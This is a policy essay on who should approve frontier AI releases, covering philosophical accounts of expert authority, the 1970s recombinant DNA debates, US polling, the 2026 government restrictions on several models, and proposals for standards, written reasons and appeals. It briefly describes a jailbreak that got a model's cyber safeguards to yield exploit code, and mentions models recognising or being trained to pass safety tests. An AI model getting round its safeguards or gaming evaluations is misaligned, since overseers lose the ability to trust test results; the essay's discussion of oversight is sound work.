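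Some of an AI board's claims would pass this test. Most reasonable people could accept that a virologist knows whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, but they need not accept that she knows how much pandemic risk is worth taking for faster medical research. AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, so a board drawn entirely from one side would have trouble persuading reasonable people on the other that it knew best.

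The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund on Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better reason than "because there are more of us". In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund conceded that majorities boss people just as much as a panel of economists with a power of review would. He accepts that some bosses are legitimate, but not because they know best.

Without a review board, the decision to approve a frontier model is currently usually made by company executives, not by public vote. Their claim to decide rests mainly on the company's ownership of the model. Ownership ordinarily lets a company sell its product, but it does not include a right to expose strangers to serious danger. A board can therefore have a better claim to decide than the executives do, even if it is not perfectly democratic.

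### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's service conception is the strongest philosophical defence of expert authority. Its main condition, which *The Service Conception* calls the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate when people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) gives the example of a passenger who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor who cannot perform the resuscitation herself tells another passenger what to do. He should follow her orders because he already has a duty to help, and obeying her is the best way to fulfil it.

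A developer has a duty not to help terrorists make weapons. If a board with better tests and no financial interest can judge more reliably whether a model would give such help, the developer meets its duty better by complying, even when it thinks the board has made a mistake. The board's power then depends on its usefulness to those who must obey it, not on its expertise alone.

Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, where she explains that it requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about an authority's legitimacy. A committee that keeps its decisions secret, as OpenAI's does, would have difficulty meeting this condition.

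Viehoff sets a stricter condition, that obeying an expert helps only if people are better at recognising the expert than at answering the original question. People can often recognise technical skill they lack, since someone who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. But they can judge another person's moral record only by their own moral views, so citizens with different values would recognise different moral experts, and no single board could become the authority for all of them. An outsider could check whether an AI board's forecasts about hacking came true, but not whether the board had accepted the right amount of risk.

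Viehoff also distinguishes between expertise as a reason to obey someone and expertise as only a reason to appoint them to an office whose authority has another source. The second suggests a better basis for a review board's authority, which a statute could supply. The legislature would give the board its power and require qualified members, much as it does with judges. People would then have to comply because of the law that created the board, even if they doubted that its members were the country's best scientists.

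A private body such as SAFA, the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned, would most likely have to base its right to decide on the consent of the companies that join. The founders' consent would be real, but if governments or customers later insisted on SAFA's approval, other developers would have little choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that David Hume compared such supposed consent to that of a man carried onto a ship against his will, who can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea. The public would not have consented either, since nobody asked it to join.

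Jason Brennan, a philosopher who is sceptical of democracy, argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that people who impose a high-stakes decision on others by force must be reasonable and competent, and must decide in a reasonable and competent way. He believes universal suffrage violates this principle. On Econlib (2011), however, he distinguished his view from the claim that expertise gives someone a right to power. Incompetence is a reason to deny people power, but that doesn't settle which competent people should have it.

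Brennan's principle would rule out both a popular vote on each model and an expert board that decides too hastily. Even individually brilliant members could decide incompetently if they had to approve a model after a few days, using tests it might have recognised as tests.

### The value judgement inside the verdict

Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose a society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and officials and experts work out the means. Viehoff similarly accepts that if citizens have democratically taken on a duty to limit infectious disease, the government's chief scientist may have authority over how to do it. For AI, a legislature could decide how much danger to accept in return for which benefits, and a board could determine whether each model was within that limit.

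This arrangement answers much of Estlund's objection, but only if the board's technical verdict leaves the choice of aims to others. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that such verdicts contain value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

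Suppose two boards review the same model and agree that there is a 1 per cent chance that its release would lead to a catastrophe. Let p be that chance, B the benefit if nothing goes wrong, and H the net harm if the catastrophe happens. On average, release does more good than harm if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

which is true whenever p is below B ÷ (B + H). The first board considers the catastrophe 50 times as bad as the benefit is good. Its limit is 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent, so it approves the model. The second considers the catastrophe 200 times as bad, which makes its limit 1 in 201, or about 0.5 per cent, and it refuses.

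Both boards have read the tests correctly, but they may disagree about how to weigh deaths against earlier cures, or how much to count people who are not yet born. A third board might reject the calculation altogether because its members believe nobody may impose a risk of mass death on people who have not agreed to it, whatever the average benefit.

If experts reported the 1 per cent and let elected officials decide, the experts would still have to make judgments of their own. A scientist who reports a probability of 1 per cent has already accepted the claim that the evidence supports 1 per cent and not 3, and has had to decide when to stop checking. Rudner made this point before Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to him in 1956 that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave it to others to act on them.

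Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's argument in 2000 with examples of value judgements made much earlier in research. In one, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about how many contained tumours. An expert who worries most about missing a poison has reason to count borderline slides as containing tumours, while one who worries about needless regulation has reason not to. A specialist grading a model's advice on growing a virus faces the same choice when an answer is half right.

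Such judgements do not make the experts' figures arbitrary, since most slides and most answers are not borderline. The graders could also mark the doubtful cases and calculate the result twice, once counting them as dangerous and once as harmless. If the model was within the legal limit both times, the graders' values would not have affected the outcome. If only one result was within the limit, whoever set it should know that the experts' caution, or lack of it, had decided the case.

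### Recombinant DNA in the 1970s

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974, 11 scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments until they had assessed the danger.

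About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The meeting brought technical knowledge and speed to the decision, and researchers kept to the pause even though no law required it. But the researchers were judging their own work. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, which narrowed a broad public question to how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory.

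An expert committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar conclusions into detailed guidelines, published on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the safest experiments to P4 for the most dangerous. The NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grants, so the guidelines were enforceable, unlike the Asilomar agreement. But they did not bind privately funded companies, and the NIH was regulating research that it also funded and wanted to succeed.

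Nearly all the committee's first members were scientists. At the end of 1978 the government enlarged it to 25 members and brought in people with backgrounds in law, ethics and public health. The new members could raise questions that specialists might not think of, but the scientists could still outvote them. The larger committee was harder to run, but it kept relaxing the rules as evidence accumulated that the early fears had been exaggerated.

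Public participation went furthest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The city council held two packed public hearings. At the second, on 7 July 1976, it voted five to four for a three-month moratorium on experiments at containment levels P3 and P4 and created its own review board, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

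Some residents wanted the board to consist of supporters and opponents of the research, along with a few neutral citizens. The city manager explained in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had rejected this because it would tend to set members against each other. He instead chose local residents, including a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases and a public health nurse. He asked them whether research at level P3 might harm public health in the city, and had them examine the NIH's guidelines.

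The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH's rules, with some extra restrictions. According to The Harvard Crimson, George Wald, a prominent opponent of the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, praised the members' work. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the city council adopted the recommendations in February 1977. Cambridge's rules went further than the federal ones. The National Library of Medicine notes that they required specific safety training for workers and a place for laboratory technicians on each institution's safety committee. Technicians handled the bacteria every day, so they had good reason to care about precautions that professors might treat as a formality.

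After seven months of delay, the lay board reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts. But the review let the people who would have been exposed to an accident examine the evidence through a body that answered to their own council, and even a leading opponent respected the process. It also put the city's researchers at a disadvantage, because scientists elsewhere could do experiments that they could not.

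Cambridge is an imperfect precedent for AI. The residents considered one type of research in one city and had several months to learn about it. An AI board might have 30 days to judge a model that people would use worldwide. Citizens could not repeat the Cambridge process for every release, but they could use it to decide what kinds of danger should stop a release.

### Whom Americans trust

Five American surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked who should judge or control the safety of AI. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported a 2025 Gallup survey. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) was a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The other three, from the summer of 2026, were AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* and Just Capital's *Americans Are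 Worried About AI Safety*.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Nationally representative, US adults | Who should test AI systems for safety before release? | Independent experts 72%; government 48%; each company 37% |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of AI companies |
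| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | Required 65%; voluntary 22% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%; AI companies 15%; not sure 35% |
| Just Capital | 1,000 US adults | Who should monitor AI safety? | Federal agency like the FDA 23%; industry coalition 18%; international board of industry experts 13%; not sure 20% |

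Independent experts did well when pollsters offered them as an option, and AI companies usually did badly. But Gallup asked who should run the tests, which is a much smaller role than deciding whether to release a model. None of the questions in the table included a small panel of independent experts with a veto, so the surveys give only indirect evidence of what people would think of one.

Verasight's question about who should have the final say came closest to testing the argument from expertise. The answer favouring companies included a reason, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", while the answer favouring the government gave none. Still, only 15 per cent of respondents chose companies. Respondents may have rejected the argument, or they may have accepted it but distrusted the companies' motives.

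The wording affected the results in other ways. In the same survey, 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 81 per cent supported letting the federal government block a system "if it is found to pose a risk". Those questions had no "not sure" option. Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe, and let them answer that they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Fifty-six per cent chose that answer, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic. Many people apparently support oversight in principle without a firm view on who should do it.

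The AI Policy Institute recruited its respondents from online panels that people choose to join, and its description of mandatory standards mentioned bioweapons and loss of human control, which probably made the standards more attractive. Even so, 62 per cent preferred government-led standards and 24 per cent preferred company-led ones, and wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Bryson Gillette found, however, that respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can already do most often chose the technology companies to make the decisions.

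Trust in the government also depends on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. The parties were much closer on the principle of public control, and Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans would give the government the final say in disputes. A board that both parties helped appoint might keep more of this support after an election than one seen as the president's.

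### People in other countries

An American board's decisions would affect people who have no vote in the United States. If it approved a dangerous open-weight model, people in Kenya could be harmed as easily as Americans. Hospitals abroad would also lose a useful tool if the board refused a safe model.

In 2006, the political scientist Robert Keohane and the philosopher Allen Buchanan proposed a standard for institutions with such international effects. Under their standard, an institution should respect basic human rights, do more good than any feasible alternative, and keep to its own stated rules and purposes. It should also have the continuing consent of democratic states and give outsiders enough information to challenge its conduct and its aims. They do not require world elections, which nobody could hold in the foreseeable future.

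By this standard, an American board might be better for foreigners than no board, but it would lack their governments' consent. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Press reports that the White House wanted new models withheld from British testers gave these allies another reason for doubt.

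Giving every ally a veto would block too many models, as happens when several boards must all consent. The board could instead share its test results with allied institutes, reserve some advisory seats for their experts, and hear objections before it decides. Foreign governments have the strongest claim to be heard on open-weight models, which they cannot keep out of their own countries. Some Americans would apparently welcome outside involvement, since respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey put international scientific organisations among the three bodies they most wanted to make the decisions.

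### Giving the public a say

The simplest way to connect a board to the public is to put ordinary citizens on it. American boards that approve research on human subjects must have at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific, and one with no other connection to the institution. But a single layperson among specialists may find it hard to speak up, and members with less technical skill can make a majority vote less accurate. A board could avoid losing accuracy by letting only specialists vote on what a model can do, and giving public members a vote on whether the risk is acceptable. It would need several public members for their votes to matter.

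A citizens' assembly involves more people than a small board. Organisers select members at random so that they resemble the population in age, sex and region, and the members hear evidence over several weekends before making recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, which had 99 citizens and a judge as chair, recommended removing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI could consider how much risk of a cyberattack people would accept for better medical research, but it would be far too slow to review each model.

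The organisers of an assembly have considerable influence because they choose the witnesses and frame the questions. Estlund's question about what makes someone the boss also applies to the members, since being typical of the population does not give 99 people a right to rule it. Ireland dealt with this by sending its assembly's recommendations to parliament and then to all voters.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes a science court in *Politics and Expertise* (2021). The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had suggested one in 1967, with scientists as the judges. In Pamuk's version, experts with competing views present their evidence and question each other before a jury of citizens. Such a court could consider whether a test for biological danger was reliable enough to use in approval decisions, and the questioning might expose value judgements that a joint expert report would hide. But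 the format could make a fringe opinion seem as well supported as a common one, and jurors could not easily hear classified evidence. A few hearings a year on disputed methods would be more practical than one for every model.

The Council on Foreign Relations warns that people would not trust a board that measured only the harms companies and security agencies feared and ignored effects on jobs, privacy and inequality. Even if the law let the board refuse a model only for a few severe dangers, to guard against favouritism and censorship, the board could still study these wider effects and publish its findings.

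A legislature would have to choose those dangers and could also set the level of risk at which a board must refuse a model. This comes closest to Christiano's division of labour, and the British MPs' plan is a version of it in which ministers would set the limit. It is hard to write a limit that reviewers can apply. They would struggle to enforce a ban on any model with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a pandemic, for example, because nobody can estimate such a chance reliably. A more workable law would require refusal if novices who used the model completed certain laboratory tasks much more often than novices who used only a search engine. The legislature would then have to decide how large a difference to allow.

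Fixed limits can also become outdated. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, and the rule began to threaten bans on substances whose danger was negligible. When the FDA proposed banning the sweetener saccharin in 1977 after tests on rats, Congress kept it on sale. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues from the rule until 1996. AI tests change much faster than food chemistry, so a legislature that set a limit for models would need to review it every year or two, using the board's evidence.

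## To whom a board answers

A legislature that limits how much risk a board may accept also needs a way to hold the board accountable, by checking whether it respects the limit and responding if it does not. The most widely used definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who in 2007 described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

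For a decision about an AI model, the definition leads to five questions:

1. Who decided?
2. What standard did they apply?
3. What reasons did they give?
4. Which forum could question them and judge the answer?
5. What could happen to them, or to their decision, if the forum was not satisfied?

A board may answer to a court, a legislature, an auditor or its members' own profession. A judge would ask whether the board had obeyed the law, while other scientists would ask whether it had understood the tests, so the board could satisfy one but not the other.

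Transparency is different from accountability. A board that published every test result would be transparent, but it would not be accountable if nobody could make its members answer questions about the results. A secret body can still be accountable to a few people, as American intelligence agencies are to the congressional committees that see their classified files.

Control also differs from accountability, mainly because it usually comes before the decision. A president who tells board members how to vote controls them, even if they never explain their votes to anyone. Nobody may tell judges what to decide, but they normally have to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn their rulings. A board could be independent and accountable in the same way, provided its members can lose their jobs for misconduct but not for unwelcome verdicts.

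### The American review of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government twice decided who could use a new frontier model. No expert board took part, so the two cases show what a board would have to improve on.

President Trump's executive order on AI security came first, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would select together with the government. Under a standard closing clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce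 in court against the United States, so a developer that thought officials had misapplied the order could not sue under it.

Ten days later the Commerce Department acted under a different law. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it shut off both models for all customers. The advocacy group Protect Democracy later sued for the government's records. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company had 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

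Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not specify the danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but had received only verbal evidence. It described the method as asking the model to read some code and repair the flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. TechCentral reports that researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak, and that in one case the model produced code for exploiting a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish its own assessment, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

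The department first let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, without disclosing who they were or how it had chosen them. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, it lifted the controls on both models.

By then, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it supplied names and the government gave feedback.

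CAISI, the government's testing centre, then examined the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The administration lifted the limits by 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available the next day.

### The framework nobody may read

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by their deadline at the start of August but refused to publish it. An unnamed White House official conceded to reporters that it was not classified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the White House went through the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

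Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Several officials would run the review, rather than a single agency. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, although nobody can withdraw them after a mistaken release. Companies that publish weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

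Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and went to court on 1 September. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One exemption the government claimed is for classified information. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless somebody had classified all or part of the framework since then.

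Review results are as hard to obtain as the rules. In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's findings or even disclose that it took place. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but the public cannot check what the review found.

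### The five questions applied

| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The Commerce Department issued the directive; the part others played is unclear | Two White House offices asked for the limits; it is unclear who agreed to lift them |
| What standard? | None published | None published |
| What reasons? | National security, without details | Security concerns, known mainly through the press |
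| Which forum? | Talks with the government that had issued the directive | Talks with the government that had made the request |
| What consequence? | Both models off the general market for up to 18 days; none known for officials | About two weeks of restricted access; none known for officials |

To whom a board answers is less clear than its official affiliation suggests. The Brennan Center points out that the executive order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in developing the tests. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were clashing over how to respond to the new models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that each can plausibly point to someone else.

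A company that thinks an agency has acted arbitrarily would normally go to court. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually sue under in such cases. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional objections, but that would have taken longer than the 18 days it spent negotiating. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because it had agreed to a request.

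Congress was not much better placed, since legislators could complain about the outcome but could not examine rules that officials had not shown them. In August, Senate Democrats called the administration's AI governance "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

A year earlier, the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman had described the general pattern in *Presidential Regulation* (2025), which examines cases in which a president imposes economic rules directly instead of leaving them to an agency. The president relies on his own powers, including broad ones Congress has given him for emergencies and national security. Courts defer to him more than they would to an agency, and he does not have to follow the procedures that bind agencies, such as inviting public comments on a proposed rule. Meyer and Sitaraman conclude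 that such regulation is less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or ordinary rulemaking. Congressional gridlock encourages it, as do court decisions that make ordinary agency rules harder to defend.

Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this description to both restrictions of June 2026. It fits the request to OpenAI well. It fits the directive to Anthropic less well, because an agency issued it under a statute. Even so, the exemption in export law left the company with few of the protections that usually come with agency action.

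### The case for speed and secrecy

The government had a serious argument for acting quickly. Even a critic of the export controls conceded in Lawfare that a model with Mythos's abilities could help a hostile actor attack fragile financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. If officials believed on a Friday afternoon that the safeguards had failed, a month of hearings would have come too late. The limits on GPT-5.6 reportedly had a similar purpose, which was to let American intelligence agencies look for threats before foreign governments and criminals could use the model (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, 2026).

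Secrecy also has a justification, because an attacker who knew which tests a model had failed would know what to try, and a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to pass them. Semafor's *View* adds that the science is too immature for a real safety certificate, so the framework's main use is to give the government a head start in cyber offence and defence. It argues that there is not yet much of a standard to hide, but accepts that secret tests do not inspire confidence.

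These reasons justify hiding far less than the government hid. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, gives a useful precedent in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). For decades, export rules for encryption and computer hardware have included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. A company could work out whether it needed a licence without learning how the government would attack its product. An AI framework could likewise publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the review's time limit and its possible outcomes without helping an attacker much.

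Urgency is also a better reason for postponing an explanation than for never giving one. A police officer can stop a car and explain afterwards. The Commerce Department could have suspended Fable 5 on Friday and given Anthropic its evidence in writing the following week.

### What a board would have changed

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, put the missing standard at the centre of his criticism. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written while GPT-5.6 was still under restriction, he argued that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model approved, including the officials who approved it. As long as no standard existed, he expected the answer to every request for a general release to be "no". (He notes that his views are not those of OpenAI, which had a great deal at stake.)

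His prediction was too pessimistic, since the government let both companies go ahead within weeks. But the criticism behind it still holds. Nobody outside the talks can say what changed between the refusal and the approval, so the next developer learned only that it should expect to negotiate.

A board with a published protocol would correct much of this. Its members would be identifiable, and two companies with similar results could compare how the board had treated them. Ball also complained about a lack of expertise. Within days of hiring a new head of CAISI who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the administration had dismissed him, and CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. A standing board would at least have members with experience of frontier models.

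A board might well have approved Fable 5. Before the launch, Anthropic had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups, and none of the testers found a jailbreak that worked broadly. The narrower one that alarmed officials was discovered after release. A board that only examined models beforehand would have had no role on 12 June, and the Commerce Department could still have acted alone. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's proposed standards body would handle such flaws through a managed repair process but leave the government's export-control powers intact. To settle who decides, Congress would have to require officials to go through the board, or at least to explain to it why they had not.

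A board would also inherit the secrecy if its evidence came from the NSA. Small expert panels are not open by default. In September 2026 the Pentagon set up Project Meridian, an advisory panel on military technology with Elon Musk among its leaders. Watchdog groups sued, alleging that the panel ignored legal duties to hold public meetings and give access to its records. In November a federal judge called its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered that its emails and drafts be preserved, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The case is unresolved.

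The law the groups relied on covers federal advisory committees. A federal commission with the power to decide would have a separate duty to hold open meetings, with exceptions for secret material. A private board would normally have neither duty, and the Freedom of Information Act would not apply to it. The industry's planned standards authority could therefore be less open than the White House framework, for which the public at least knows how many pages were withheld.

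### The panel for risky pathogen research

In the United States, a small panel has already reviewed dangerous biology research in private. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted the P3CO framework, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", which ended a three-year pause in federal funding for some experiments that make viruses more transmissible or more deadly. The agency that would fund a project, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), first judged whether the work could reasonably be expected to produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it sent the proposal to a panel of federal experts, who considered, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question. The panel then advised the agency, which made the decision.

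In its first five years the panel reviewed only three projects. It cleared two of them in 2018, both involving bird flu viruses, one in Wisconsin and one in the Netherlands. The public learned of the approvals in February 2019 from a report in *Science*. HHS would not release the panel's reasons or its membership list, and argued that publishing the reviews could expose confidential details of grant applications. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby objected that outsiders could not tell how anyone had weighed the benefits of the experiments against the risk of a pandemic.

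The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the framework in January 2023. It found no clear standard for when an agency should "reasonably anticipate" an enhanced pathogen, so risky projects might never reach the panel. It also told HHS to share more about how the review worked, including the expertise of the people involved. That month, the HHS inspector general reported on NIH's grant for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. NIH had concluded that this work did not need the panel's review, then failed to follow up promptly when a progress report was nearly two years late.

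Very few experiments are this dangerous, so a low number of cases does not prove that the panel failed. But officials at the agency that wanted to fund the research decided whether to send a project to the panel, and that was often the most important decision. The NSA's director has a similar position under the 2026 order, since a model that the director does not designate as "covered" would escape the review. Even if an AI board published its reasons for every verdict, those reasons would not cover the models it never reviewed, so somebody also has to audit the decisions to exclude models.

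In May 2024, the government issued a broader policy that made researchers and their institutions responsible for spotting risky work early. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, and that deadline passed without a new policy.

### Who gets the blame

Accountability can also make reviewers more cautious, because they are more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous model than for refusing a safe one. Investigators will want to know who voted for a model that was later used in an attack. When a board refuses a safe model, nobody can name the patients whom its medical discoveries would have saved, so nobody complains on their behalf. Drug regulators face a similar imbalance. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the American market, but regulators are not honored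 in this way for approving a good drug three months early.

The effect can be large. The board in the earlier example considered a catastrophe 50 times as bad as the benefit was good, so it set its limit at about a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. If its members expect the full blame for a catastrophe but only a tenth of the blame for lost benefits, their own limit falls to about 0.2 per cent. They will then refuse every model whose risk lies between the two figures, although the public would on average be better off with it.

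People who lose from a refusal sometimes protest publicly. In October 1988 about 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to AIDS drugs, and the agency announced quicker procedures for life-threatening illnesses that month. AI developers are a permanent lobby of this kind. Ball explains that a company earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay costs it money. The company can tell journalists exactly how much, whereas people who might be harmed in a future attack have no losses to describe yet.

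Commercial deadlines therefore push reviewers the other way, toward approval. Carpenter and his co-authors found that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines later had more safety problems, which suggests that this pressure can matter. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how recently something has gone wrong. In June 2026 officials suspended two models within days of hearing about a jailbreak, then restored them within three weeks as the commercial cost mounted. A board would face both pressures, but part-time members with academic careers might be more cautious than officials whose president wants economic growth. They gain little from a quick approval and would regret a disaster for the rest of their lives.

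### Standards and written reasons

A published standard is the easiest remedy, and the others depend on it, because a forum cannot judge a decision without one. The standard need not contain the test questions. For cyberattacks, it might require the board to determine whether a model can break into a defended network without expert help, and specify how strong the evidence must be. People could still disagree about how to apply such general requirements, but they would at least be arguing about the same question.

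De Mooy would limit a review to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Each would need a written explanation based on the published standard. The board could put the technical details in a classified annex for the developer's cleared staff and whoever hears an appeal.

In the Fable 5 case, the public part could have said that officials had seen a way around the cyber safeguards, what kind of task it worked on, and whether other models on the market could already do the same. The last point was the core of Anthropic's objection. One sentence on it would have shown whether the government had considered it, without revealing the method.

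The people whom a fact might embarrass often decide whether to classify it, so a judge or inspector general with the right clearance should be able to move material from the classified annex to the public part. The board should also have to publish its reasons automatically, because disclosure on request is too slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, Adam Marshall notes that a simple request to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days. By then, a newer model may have overtaken the one the board reviewed.

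Recorded votes would solve the problem of many hands, since each member would be answerable for their own vote. They would also help auditors find members who always favoured one company. But too much publicity can make a discussion worse. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. The economist Ellen Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage found in 2008 that members voiced disagreement less often once they knew the transcripts would be published. A board could publish the votes and a short opinion from each side, and keep the discussion private. If members had received threats, it might delay publishing the names, as long as the auditors knew them from the start.

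### Deadlines and appeals

A time limit forces the reviewer to decide, or at least to admit that it has not. De Mooy wants the release to go ahead when the time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. She also points out that in the GPT-5.6 case it was unclear what started the review period or justified extending it. Her default suits a hosted model better than published weights, because releasing weights when a review runs a day late could have permanent effects.

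An appeal should go to people who took no part in the original decision. De Mooy suggests another government authority, which could be a small tribunal with security clearance and its own technical adviser. It would need to decide within days, because a company that wins after four months has already lost most of what it wanted from the appeal. The tribunal could check, without repeating all the tests, whether the board had applied its standard to the evidence, and send the case back if it had not.

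Appeals could push a board towards approving models if it wanted to avoid being overruled. A developer will appeal against a refusal, but hardly anyone is in a position to appeal against an approval, because the people at risk have not seen the evidence and may not know they are at risk. The American court that authorises intelligence surveillance has a similar problem because it usually hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has had a list of outside lawyers, eligible for security clearances, who can present another view in important cases. An AI tribunal could have an advocate for the public with the right to see the annex and challenge an approval.

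### Audits and expiry dates

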